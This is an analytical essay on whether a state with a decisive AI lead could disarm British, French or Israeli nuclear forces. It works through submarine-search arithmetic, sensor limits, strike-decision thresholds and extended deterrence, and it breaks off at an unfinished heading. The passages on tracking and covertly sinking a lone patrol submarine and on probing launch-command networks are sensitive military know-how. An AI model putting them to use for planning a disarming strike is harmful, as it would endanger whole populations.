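# Middle-power nuclear and military deterrence against a state with a decisive AI advantage

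## Which forces do middle powers rely on, and what could a decisive AI lead do to them?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and Russia hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, but many weaker states depend on deterrence too. Britain, France and Israel have small nuclear forces of their own. Germany, Poland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others have none, and rely on an ally's nuclear forces, conventional defence, or both. The states in both groups are middle powers, meaning states with real military or economic weight that are neither the United States nor China and do not lead in the most advanced AI.

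Writers on AI and security have begun to ask whether a state far ahead of all others in AI, the AI leader, could make nuclear forces useless. It might find hidden weapons, shoot down missiles in flight, or disable the systems that carry launch orders. Much of this writing concerns the United States, China and Russia, which have hundreds or thousands of warheads. An attacker would have to destroy far fewer weapons to disarm a state with only one submarine on patrol.

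### How deterrence works

Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which ensures that the attacker suffers even if the attack succeeds. Minefields, air defences and an army that can hold ground all deter by denial, while nuclear weapons deter mostly by punishment.

A threat to retaliate deters little if an attack can destroy the means of retaliating. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on the ability to launch a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. A counterforce strike aims to prevent this by targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. Pimpale (2026) explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a completely successful counterforce strike could begin and end a war in hours, because the victim would have nothing left to retaliate with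 and the attacker would still have weapons in reserve.

As long as a weaker state can still launch a second strike, it is surprisingly well protected against a stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, illustrated this to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours by comparing the United States with Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. Contests between nuclear states depend on which side will accept more risk, and a state defending its own territory will usually accept a great deal.

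That is why a small arsenal can be enough. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *France's Nuclear Inventory* (2025), France keeps its arsenal at a level of strict sufficiency and cannot target all of an adversary's deployed nuclear forces. It does not need to, because minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage, depends only on enough warheads reaching cities or other targets of great value.

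Extended deterrence is a promise to use one's own weapons, including nuclear ones, to protect an ally. It is harder to believe than a threat to defend oneself, because the protector must risk its own cities for another country's. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) uses Ukraine as an example, arguing that American nuclear weapons did not stop the Russian invasion because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. Ukraine had no alliance treaty with the United States, so no guarantee was broken, but the same doubt applies to every guarantee. Treaties, bases and joint exercises exist partly to reduce it.

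### The forces themselves

The figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A missile submarine here means a submarine that carries nuclear-armed missiles.

| | Britain | France | Israel (all figures inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | About 225, of which 120 are operationally available | About 290 | About 90 |
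| Submarines | 4 missile submarines, one of them always in overhaul | 4 missile submarines, one of them always in overhaul; 240 warheads | 5 diesel-electric boats that may carry nuclear cruise missiles; about 10 warheads |
| Aircraft | None at present | About 50; 50 warheads | About 50; 30 warheads |
| Land missiles | None | None | About 50; 50 warheads |
| Normally at sea | One submarine with about 40 warheads | At least one submarine, with perhaps 80 warheads | Probably no warheads |

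The French figure of 80 warheads per submarine comes from dividing 240 warheads among the three submarines in service. For comparison, Kristensen and Korda estimate usable stockpiles of about 3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,400 for Russia and 620 for China.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so the figures in its column are less certain than those in the other two. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, note that Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads. They estimate that it has about 90, based on the number of aircraft and missiles that could deliver them and on American intelligence estimates. That figure is at the low end, and some analysts go as high as 300, according to Kristensen and Korda in *Israeli nuclear forces*. The entry for warheads at sea assumes that Israel stores its warheads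 apart from its launchers in peacetime. If it doesn't, its second-strike capability is stronger than the table suggests.

The bottom row matters most for a surprise attack. If an attack caught all but one of Britain's submarines in port, about 40 of its 225 warheads would be left, all on the submarine at sea. Those 40 would still do appalling damage, since each has a yield of about 100 kilotons, six or seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. France is somewhat better placed because it has more warheads on each submarine and an air force that could disperse in a crisis. It also announced in March 2026 that it would add to its stockpile. Israel's forces are the most varied of the three, though most of them are based in a small territory.

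Other middle powers have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on an ally's guarantee. Some NATO members also take part in nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps bombs in allied countries for allied aircraft to deliver in war. Kristensen and Korda count 100 to 120 such bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain, which plans to buy 12 aircraft for the role. The bombs stay in American custody, so the hosts cannot use them on their own. Poland, Canada and the Nordic members have the alliance's guarantee but host no bombs. Japan, South Korea and Australia rely on separate guarantees from Washington, and the United States keeps no nuclear bombs on their soil. Saudi Arabia's position is less clear. It signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan in September 2025, but Pakistan's defence minister has given conflicting accounts of whether the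 agreement covers nuclear weapons.

### Three ways to cancel a second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who writes with Winter-Levy, gave 80,000 Hours a short list of the ways in which a state could escape retaliation:

- destroy the rival's entire arsenal in a first strike, which means locating every weapon, submarines and mobile launchers included;
- disable the rival's nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a launch is decided and ordered;
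- build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival still manages to launch.

An attacker can combine a first strike with missile defence. The better its defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be, and a few dozen surviving warheads are much easier to intercept than a few hundred. Pimpale divides the task into six conditions that an attacker must meet at once. Two of them, destroying hardened silos and destroying mobile launchers, do not apply to Britain or France, which have neither. Arguments that Russia's or China's deterrent would survive often depend on this variety of targets, so they apply only partly to the British and French forces.

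An attacker could use AI directly for these ends. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a system for finding submarines that combines sonar recordings with magnetic readings of steel hulls and satellite radar images of the faint wake a submarine may leave on the surface. Software would detect patterns too weak for any one sensor or a human analyst to pick up, and underwater drones could then follow the suspected submarine. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work reliably, because the ocean is vast and noisy and the targeted state could use decoys and jamming.

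The most direct way to use AI against nuclear command and control is hacking. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons have no network connection to attack, and that much of the underlying technology dates from the 1950s. The systems that transmit launch orders are a more likely target. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a rival's warning systems outright, but could find enough flaws in them to confuse or delay a response. Neither article reports a successful attack on a nuclear command system, and AI's demonstrated ability to attack ordinary software is only indirect evidence of what it could do to isolated military networks.

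The other route is indirect and may matter more. AI could make weapons research and production cheap and fast enough for the leader to build systems that were previously unaffordable, such as dense constellations of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. The outcome depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. A defender that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending race, but would win it if the interceptor cost $100,000.

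Going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold fall, but the forecast is for a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor's cost level with the missile's. Even the tenfold figure is a guess, although a large saving is plausible. Pimpale relies on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work at no cost, 31 to 51 per cent of the spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and purchased parts. Some parts do sell for far more than their materials cost. A star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost a few thousand.

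Even a smaller saving would hurt a middle power, for two reasons. First, a rich AI leader can tolerate a poor exchange ratio when it has only 40 or 80 warheads to stop. Second, the middle power is slow to respond. Britain began building its next class of missile submarine in 2016, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that the first will not enter service until the early 2030s. Countermeasures have usually kept pace with new ways of finding submarines because both sides needed years to build anything. They would fall behind if an AI leader shortened its own cycle to months.

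### What would count as a decisive AI advantage

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let its holder overcome the military resistance of every other state. A state with better models, a richer economy or a stronger conventional army does not have such a lead if its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, its first owner can win proxy wars but cannot dictate to nuclear rivals. If deterrence fails, the owner could demand tribute or annex territory.

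To hold a decisive advantage, the leader must be able to defeat the forces of Russia and the leader's main AI rival as well as Britain's. It could become able to disarm middle powers such as Britain or France much sooner. Against a state without nuclear weapons, conventional superiority and doubt about whether an ally would defend that state might be enough to overcome deterrence.

No state has a decisive AI advantage today. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the frontier by about four months. If AI research done by AI doubled the leader's pace while everyone else kept to the old one, that gap would grow to sixteen months' work within a year. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling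 of AI progress attributable to AI, though it was assessing its own work. Even a middle power that can download a good model may lack the computing power, sensor data and factories to make military use of it. The hardware for a disarming strike is also mostly unbuilt. According to Pimpale, the United States will launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation in 2028. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's role in nuclear command is mainly to help with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it does not yet have a main role in targeting or launch decisions.

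### The leader as adversary, protector or coercive ally

The effect of an AI lead on a middle power depends on who holds it. If an adversary leads, a middle power with its own nuclear weapons has to consider whether its second-strike forces would survive an attack. One that relies solely on an ally's guarantee has a protector that is now technologically weaker than the adversary. Goldstein and Salib expect that a United States that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. By that reasoning, Japan or Australia could lose American protection.

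The leading state may instead be the middle power's protector. This is the more likely case for most middle powers, because the United States is the most likely leader. A lead could then make the security guarantee more believable, because an American president who expected to stop most incoming missiles would risk less by defending Warsaw or Seoul. But the ally would become more dependent, since its own forces would matter less to the alliance and it would have fewer ways to influence what the leader did.

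The remaining possibility is that an ally uses its lead to extract concessions on trade, territory or policy from states it once protected. Kristensen and Korda record significant concerns in 2025 about the reliability of the British-American nuclear partnership, but the worry was that Washington might withdraw help, not that it might threaten Britain. The same satellites that track Russian submarines can look for French ones. Britain would enter such a dispute with missiles drawn from a pool it shares with the US Navy. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* describes how France designs its missiles, submarines and aircraft under its own control.

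## How sure must an attacker be before a small arsenal stops deterring?

Britain and France have never tried to match the Soviet or Russian arsenal. They count on any attacker to weigh what it could gain by attacking against what it could lose. An attacker expects to lose less if it thinks it can destroy the small arsenal first, so the deterrent weakens as the attacker becomes more confident that it can.

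### What a small arsenal has to threaten

French officers worked out the theory in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024), the generals André Beaufre, Pierre Gallois, Charles Ailleret and Lucien Poirier shaped French doctrine, and all four were convinced of the "equalising power of the atom".

Gallois (1960), in *Apologie de l'armement nucléaire*, used Denmark to argue that a small arsenal can deter a much stronger state. He imagined a Denmark with no allies but one submarine armed with nuclear missiles. An invader might want the coast of Jutland and access to the North Sea, but Gallois thought no government would give up half a dozen large cities to get them. He made the same argument for Britain, whose 150 bombers and 60 missiles faced 1,300 Soviet bombers and hundreds of missiles. In his view,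 Soviet superiority mattered little if it could not stop Britain from burning 20 or 30 Soviet cities in retaliation.

This is proportional deterrence, the French idea that a small state need only threaten damage greater than the value of conquering it. Charles de Gaulle told the French in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake", as Fried records. The French Ministry of Armed Forces now sets a more demanding standard of "absolutely unacceptable" damage, out of all proportion to anything an aggressor could hope to gain. The number of warheads required has changed with the adversary. According to the ministry's *Time for Strategic Clarity*, France had halved its arsenal from its Cold War level by 2008 and is now enlarging it.

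Britain set itself a more specific test, the Moscow criterion, which was the ability to destroy the Soviet capital without help from allies. RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'* calls it the dominant benchmark in British policy circles in the 1960s and 70s. Moscow's missile defences made the test hard to pass. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Making a Mess of the Moscow Criterion* (2021) describes the worst case, a surprise attack that leaves Britain with one submarine on patrol and 16 missiles. Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012) recounts that Francis Pym, then defence secretary, told a cabinet committee in December 1979 that threatening Moscow was the main criterion. Pym also thought that a force that could reach command centres would deter better than one that could threaten only urban populations. SIPRI notes that since the Cold War ended, it has been less clear what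 Britain's minimum deterrent must be able to hit.

All of these standards concern the damage retaliation would do, assuming that some weapons survive. Gallois wrote that his Danish submarine deterred because no aggressor could destroy it in advance. Albert Wohlstetter had already warned in 1959, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that deterrence "is not automatic", and the version of his essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine lists Gallois among those who thought it was. That is a little unfair, because Gallois did say that missiles must be buried or, better, mobile and hidden. But he treated hiding them as a precaution that any competent state could take, and a decisive AI advantage would put that ability in doubt.

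### The attacker's sum

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the attacker's choice in a nuclear standoff as a simple expected value. Let V be the gain from a successful disarming strike, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, I the cost of the attempt and p the chance of success. Attacking beats waiting when

pV − (1 − p)D − I > 0, which is the same as p > (D + I)/(V + D).

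Suppose V is 100 and I is 5, in arbitrary units. If D is 1,000, ten times the prize, the attacker needs a chance of success above about 0.91. If D is 100, the threshold falls to about 0.53. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured V or D for a real conflict. The table shows the threshold when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Threshold if D = 1,000 | Threshold if D = 100 |
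|---|---|---|
| Base case (V = 100, I = 5) | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| The attacker keeps the prize even if retaliation follows | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Waiting costs the attacker 50 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| The prize is worth 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The attempt itself costs 50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Surviving forces have only an even chance of firing back | 0.83 | 0.05 |

The second row is closest to Gallois's own example. In Tan's condition a failed strike gains nothing, but an invader of Denmark could take Jutland and still lose its own cities. This hardly changes the result when D is ten times V, but if D only equals V, the prize almost offsets the loss, and a 5 per cent chance of escaping retaliation is enough to tempt the attacker. So damage slightly greater than the prize, which is all that proportional deterrence requires, protects a state only if its weapons are almost certain to survive. The French ministry's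 wording allows a much larger margin for error.

Tan also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting. In a crisis it may lose a great deal, because the other side might fire first or the attacker's lead might be about to disappear. Henry Rowen writes in his introduction to *Getting MAD* (Sokolski, 2004) that American analysts in the 1950s thought a vulnerable force made it attractive to strike first, and more so when both sides were vulnerable.

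The threshold also depends on V, the value of the prize. Gallois could treat V as small because he was thinking of one country's territory. But a state that leads in AI might want to disarm Britain or France to gain something larger, such as a free hand in the rest of Europe. If V and D are both 1,000, the threshold falls to 50%.

D is even harder to estimate. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Human Factor Deterrence* (1964) reports estimates from the time that the United States might accept anywhere from two million to almost 100 million deaths in a nuclear exchange. Some analysts argued that the Soviet Union, having lost 25 to 30 million people in the Second World War, would accept such losses again, while others argued that it would do almost anything to avoid them. An attacker that relied heavily on AI might also come to care less about losses. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second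 Strike*, an online essay, points out that dispersed AI systems, unlike people, can be restored from backups after an attack. The essay's author replies that a democracy would still want to be nearly certain of escaping a catastrophic response, while an authoritarian government might have fewer qualms.

### One boat or ten

The attacker's chance of success, p, depends partly on how many targets it must destroy. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding each submarine at sea, independently of the others, and sinks every one it finds. Present-day detection rates may be far lower than 0.9. The attacker would eliminate a force of one submarine with probability 0.9, two with 0.81, four with 0.66 and ten with about 0.35. To have a 0.9 chance of eliminating all ten, it would need about a 0.99 chance of finding each.

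With one boat on patrol and D at 1,000, the attacker's chance of success is just below the 0.91 it needs. A second boat would give the defender a comfortable margin. If D is only 100, the defender would need seven boats at sea to bring the attacker's chance below the threshold, and neither Britain nor France has that many.

Assuming that each boat's chance of survival is independent overstates the benefit of a larger fleet. Boats of one class make similar noises and leave similar wakes, so a method that finds one may well find the others. If the method works against either the whole class or none of it, an attacker is about as likely to eliminate ten boats as one. In that case, a second boat adds little, and a different kind of weapon, such as France's aircraft, adds more.

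### Would a leader gamble on an untested system?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any leader would act on figures like these. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would also have to believe that the system had seen through every decoy and countermeasure. No one can rehearse a disarming strike, and testing malware on the real command network might look like the start of one. Acting on the adviser's word would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive strike.

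In the formula, this claim means that D is enormous compared with V. If D were 10,000 and V still 100, the threshold would be 0.99, and no untested system could justify that much confidence.

The argument is weaker when the deterrent depends on a single submarine at sea. The attacker can sink it with a torpedo, and the loss might pass for an accident for some hours, though the attacker would still have to deal with the submarines in port. The attacker can also test the hardest step, finding the submarine, in peacetime by using its AI system to predict the location and sending a drone or an attack submarine to check.

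An attacker would need a little over thirty correct predictions in a row, each independent of the others, to be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is above 0.91. Five in a row would support a rate above 0.53. Predictions made during one patrol are not independent, and one British boat relieves another only every few months, so thirty separate patrols would take around a decade and five would take a year or two. Even then, the attacker would have tested its predictions only against the boat's peacetime habits. A captain who expected war could change course, go silent or release decoys that no one had seen before.

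The case for restraint therefore survives, but in a weaker form. An attacker facing a one-boat force can gather real evidence about it, but how that boat would behave in an actual attack remains untested. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar view. It accepts that a state with a large technological lead could carry out a disarming strike, but doubts that the state could be certain enough to start one. It still judges small nuclear powers significantly easier to disarm than China or Russia.

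Experts also disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Winter-Levy described two views to 80,000 Hours. Most academics think destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still be devastating. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Partial success is less likely against a single submarine, because its missiles survive or are lost together, unless missile defences stop some of them after launch.

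Greater accuracy may reduce the number of people a counterforce strike would kill. Pimpale cites a 2017 study by Keir Lieber of Georgetown and Daryl Press of Dartmouth, who found that modern missiles are far more precise than their Cold War predecessors and that further improvements could cut the average miss to a few metres. The distance at which a blast destroys a hardened target grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, so a missile that lands ten times closer can destroy the same target with about a thousandth of the yield. Cold War planners planned to use warheads of hundreds of kilotons to be sure of destroying a silo, and the fallout would have killed millions. Pimpale estimates that accurate low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from a counterforce strike to tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars that states have been willing to start.

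Britain and France have no silos, so this applies less directly to them than to Russia or China, but it does apply to their bases and to Israel's aircraft and land missiles. In the formula, I includes the revulsion that mass killing would provoke. If a less bloody method cut I from 50 to 5, the threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.91 with D at 1,000, and from 0.75 to 0.53 with D at 100. When D is large, fear of retaliation provides most of the deterrence, so the taboo on killing millions matters less than it does when D is small.

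### Does resolve make up for a weaker force?

A small state's willingness to take risks in its own defence might offset its weaker force. According to a Kirkus review of his book on deterrence, Gallois defined dissuasion as the value of the weapons multiplied by the threatened nation's intention to use them.

Gallois acknowledged that using a small arsenal may be suicidal. Britain could destroy Soviet cities but not Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union would then probably destroy Britain. He granted that Denmark might prefer servitude to annihilation, but argued that no aggressor would dare to bet on it when the penalty for a wrong guess was so large. He also conceded that an aggressor would fear a national deterrent only in quite exceptional circumstances. Policy Exchange's *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan* makes the same point about Britain today, arguing that its weapons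 deter only if adversaries believe it might use them in extreme conditions.

The last row of the table quantifies this. If the attacker thinks there is only an even chance that a surviving submarine would fire, and expects to keep the prize if it doesn't, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.83 with D at 1,000. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold falls to about 0.14. A low-casualty strike of the kind Pimpale describes makes such doubts more reasonable, because the victim would still have most of its cities to lose.

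High stakes can remove those doubts about a government's will, but they cannot make up for lost weapons. Gallois multiplies will by weapons, so if no weapons survive, the product is zero. The safety of a government with total resolve and one submarine therefore depends entirely on that submarine surviving. Resolve does help a small state resist pressure short of a disarming strike, because an attacker unsure of finding the submarine has strong reason to believe that a nation facing conquest would use it.

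### When belief is enough

The p in the formula is the attacker's estimate, which may be wrong. An AI leader that puts its chance of success at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6 will attack a force that has a 0.4 chance of surviving, and both countries will suffer for the mistake. Underestimating p protects the defender, because a leader that could find the submarine but does not trust its own system will hold back.

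The Modern War Institute expects AI to add to this uncertainty because it will help states deceive as well as detect. A lead in either hiding or finding may be brief and hard to judge at the time. Lasting doubt could push states into arms races and more aggressive spying, but also make a first strike less tempting.

Deterrence also depends on what the defender believes. Pimpale argues that governments will react to a possible disarming capability before anyone has built one, by enlarging their arsenals, shortening decision times and threatening the AI leader's satellites and chip supply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise attributes the risks that states take when they bring AI into nuclear forces partly to beliefs about technological progress, as well as to the progress itself. A British government that had lost faith in its submarine patrol might give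 way in a crisis when it could have held out, which would give the AI leader much of the benefit of a disarming strike without having to prove it could carry one out.

The reverse danger is that the defender does not notice a weakness. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals would see a new network of ocean sensors or interceptors being built and would have time to respond. They might see nothing if the leader became much better at analysing data it already collects. Britain could then keep relying on a submarine that the AI leader had learned to track.

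## Could AI find the missile submarines of Britain, France or Israel?

To disarm Britain or France, an attacker must know where the submarine is when the strike begins and have a weapon close enough to sink it before it can fire, so one good sighting is not enough. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains the stages of such a hunt, using Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines as examples. The same stages apply to a small fleet, but an attacker may be able to skip the hardest one.

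### From search to attack

The hunt starts with a search, because most sensors can pick up a quiet submarine only from a few kilometres away. Suppose n hunters move at speed v, each sweeping a strip of width W (twice its detection range), through an area A for a time t. If the submarine moves about without knowing where they are, the chance of detecting it at least once is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−nvWt/A).

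Sweeping an area equal to the whole search zone gives only a 63 per cent chance of finding the submarine, because it can move into water that the hunters have already searched. A 95 per cent chance takes three times as long. In Stefanick's example, two attack submarines (which hunt ships and other submarines) search 600,000 square kilometres for one missile submarine. They travel at 10 km/h, detect everything within 10 km and never raise a false alarm, but they still need about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance.

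A British or French boat in the Atlantic has far more room. The table applies the same formula to one boat, assuming an area of 10 million square kilometres.

| Hunters | Time for a 95 per cent chance of one detection |
|---|---|
| 10 attack submarines with a 10 km detection range | 625 days |
| The same, with 40 per cent more range | About 445 days |
| The same as the first row, but in only 1 million km² | 62 days |
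| 1,000 underwater drones with a 1 km range | 62 days |
| 1,000 underwater drones with a 10 km range | 6 days |
| 1,000 aircraft at 400 km/h with a 1 km range | A day and a half |

These times are optimistic because they leave out false alarms. A more sensitive detector misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres, a single sweep of the ocean would produce 10,000 contacts, at most a few of them real. The hunters would have to identify each one, and a sensor that only listens gives them a contact's direction but not a reliable distance.

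Tracking a submarine is harder than detecting it once, because the hunter has to detect it again before it moves too far. A boat travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 240 km after a day and within about 1,700 km after a week, a search area 49 times as large. Software can join scattered contacts into a track, but it can also join false contacts into a convincing track of a submarine that isn't there. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system fails even with unlimited computing power. Better AI cannot remove that limit unless the sensors also improve.

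The last step is to attack the submarine. A torpedo at 90 km/h takes nearly seven minutes to cover 10 km, so the attacker has to keep a weapon near the submarine for as long as it wants the option of a disarming strike.

### What the sensors can pick up

Passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller, is the most important sensor because sound travels far better through water than light or radio. It detects fast submarines much farther away than slow ones, so missile submarines patrol slowly. A Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait near Okinawa, reported by Stefanick, estimated that an American ship towing a line of hydrophones would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at up to 49 km. It estimated that a large array on the seabed would detect the slow one at 5 to 63 km.

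AI could recognise a submarine in noise where existing software or a tired operator would miss it. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that this is the only technology in the debate that can improve detection, and calls the gain evolutionary. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of distance, so software that needed only half as strong a signal would extend the range by about 40 per cent. The second row of the table shows the time this would save, but the search would still take well over a year.

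Training such software also takes recordings of the right submarines in many kinds of water, and few navies have them. CIMSEC's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* points out that passive sonar lacks the civilian uses that radar and lidar have, so a lead in commercial AI may not carry over quickly to sonar. The neural networks in published work still do worse when the signal is weak relative to background noise, according to Stefanick, and nobody has shown how well they perform when moved from one stretch of ocean to another.

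*Climate Change and Military Power* simulated sound in the seas of 1970–1999 and 2070–2099 and found that warming could make submarines significantly harder to hear beyond the Bay of Biscay. The effect was moderate in the Greenland Sea and small near Tenerife. The simulations cover only how sound fades with distance, and the later period is more than forty years away.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives it time to turn away. Placing silent receivers far from the transmitter makes it harder for the submarine to know which way is safe. AI could combine the echoes and choose where to put the receivers, but hull coatings and the shape of the seabed would still weaken or scatter the sound.

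Magnetic sensors detect the distortion that a steel hull makes in the Earth's field. This signal falls with the cube of distance, and the usual range is about 1 km. Some developers claim that quantum magnetometers could reach 6 km. That would take a sensor 216 times as sensitive, which would also pick up weaker decoys and far more natural variation. AI can filter out some of the background, but it can't change how quickly the signal weakens with distance.

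Radar satellites cannot detect a submerged hull, only the wake it may leave on the surface. Pimpale expects a large constellation to watch the oceans almost continuously in any weather. Submarines do produce such wakes, but Chinese simulations cited by Stefanick show that the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. These conditions are often met when a missile submarine patrols the North Atlantic. AI might pick out a fainter wake, but using more satellites to observe the surface more often would not help if it carries no usable trace.

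Lidar, which measures the reflection of laser pulses, could in principle find even a stationary submarine. Pimpale says that some wavelengths reach 200 metres down, within normal operating depths, though only in clear weather. Stefanick calculates that a satellite passing over at 7,000 metres per second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to place three on a hull 10 metres wide. At one joule per pulse, that requires a 2-kilowatt laser, which would light only one narrow line of sea. Covering a strip 10 km wide with lines 100 metres apart would take a hundred times the power, and could still miss a submarine lying parallel to the lines. AI could distinguish a hull from a whale in the returns, but only when cloud did not block the light.

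Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only temporary positions, and that underwater drones would have to do the tracking. He expects AI-led research to make the drones much better at operating alone, but energy would remain a problem. A Chinese design study cited by Stefanick found that a large drone with a new hydrogen power system could travel 2,780 km in about twelve days at 9 km/h, but only 560 km at 19 km/h. A submarine could therefore escape by travelling faster than the drone or staying at sea longer.

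The drones would therefore have to hand over to one another wherever the submarine went. Stefanick assumes a signalling range of 10 km and calculates that a grid across 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or repair. Doubling the range would cut the number to 25,000, but the louder signal would be easier for the submarine to hear.

### Known physics and cheap machines

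In an earlier talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez made order-of-magnitude estimates of what the sensors most often discussed in the debate could do. He concluded that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors did not address the limits that matter, and that satellites and lidar would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. In his 2026 article, he judges it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and thinks new technology will protect submarines sooner than it exposes them, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home.

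*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) reached almost the opposite conclusion. It judged that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s, and expected better ways of hiding submarines to lower the odds only from "very likely" to "likely". The next British and French missile submarines will still be in service then.

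Their estimate came from a two-day workshop in 2019 and a program that combines uncertain opinions. Every question started at even odds. The team then judged how strongly progress in one field would drive progress in another, giving 90 per cent to fast-moving fields such as computing and 75 per cent to slower ones such as batteries, and added observations from published papers. Of the three factors that fed directly into the final answer, knowledge of ocean geography and the ability to integrate many sensors each pushed towards transparency at 90 per cent, and better hiding pushed against it at 75 per cent, so a forecast of transparency was to be expected.

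Bradbury and colleagues also call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect a large anomalous object in it, but an attacker would have to follow that object for weeks despite decoys and jamming. Their approach has the advantage of allowing for sensors nobody has invented yet. Sanchez can show that today's proposals fall short, but a survey of known technology is weak evidence about what unknown science could make possible in thirty years.

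Asia Times reports bolder forecasts, including the view of David Stupples, a British systems engineer, that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. It also reports Chinese articles claiming that a networked system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a defence institute in London, reply that this would take layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the target's sounds.

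Pimpale and Stefanick mostly agree about the physics. Both accept that radar can see some wakes, that clouds block lidar and that satellites alone cannot keep track of a submarine. They disagree about how much equipment an attacker could afford. Stefanick calls the 100,000-drone grid impractical. At an assumed price of $1 million per drone, the grid would cost $100 billion. Pimpale's tenfold saving would bring that down to $10 billion, which a superpower could pay.

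Pimpale's case is therefore weak on satellites, where the signal may be missing, and stronger on drones and aircraft, where adding more of them directly shortens the search. The last row of the table uses the ordinary range of a magnetic sensor. No known law of physics rules out a thousand aircraft carrying such sensors. But keeping that many in the air over the Atlantic would take a fleet of several thousand, Britain would notice them, and false alarms might overwhelm the search.

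The other open question is how fast research will move. Sanchez and Stefanick assess AI that processes sensor data, and they do not base their forecasts on AI that does the research itself. If such AI compressed twenty years of work into five, their forecast of "decades" would be too long. But experiments at sea would still take time, because researchers have to test a new detector against real submarines in different seasons and waters. On present evidence, Sanchez and Stefanick have the better case about searching the open ocean, though it would weaken if the AI leader began building tens of thousands of long-range drones.

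### The American precedent

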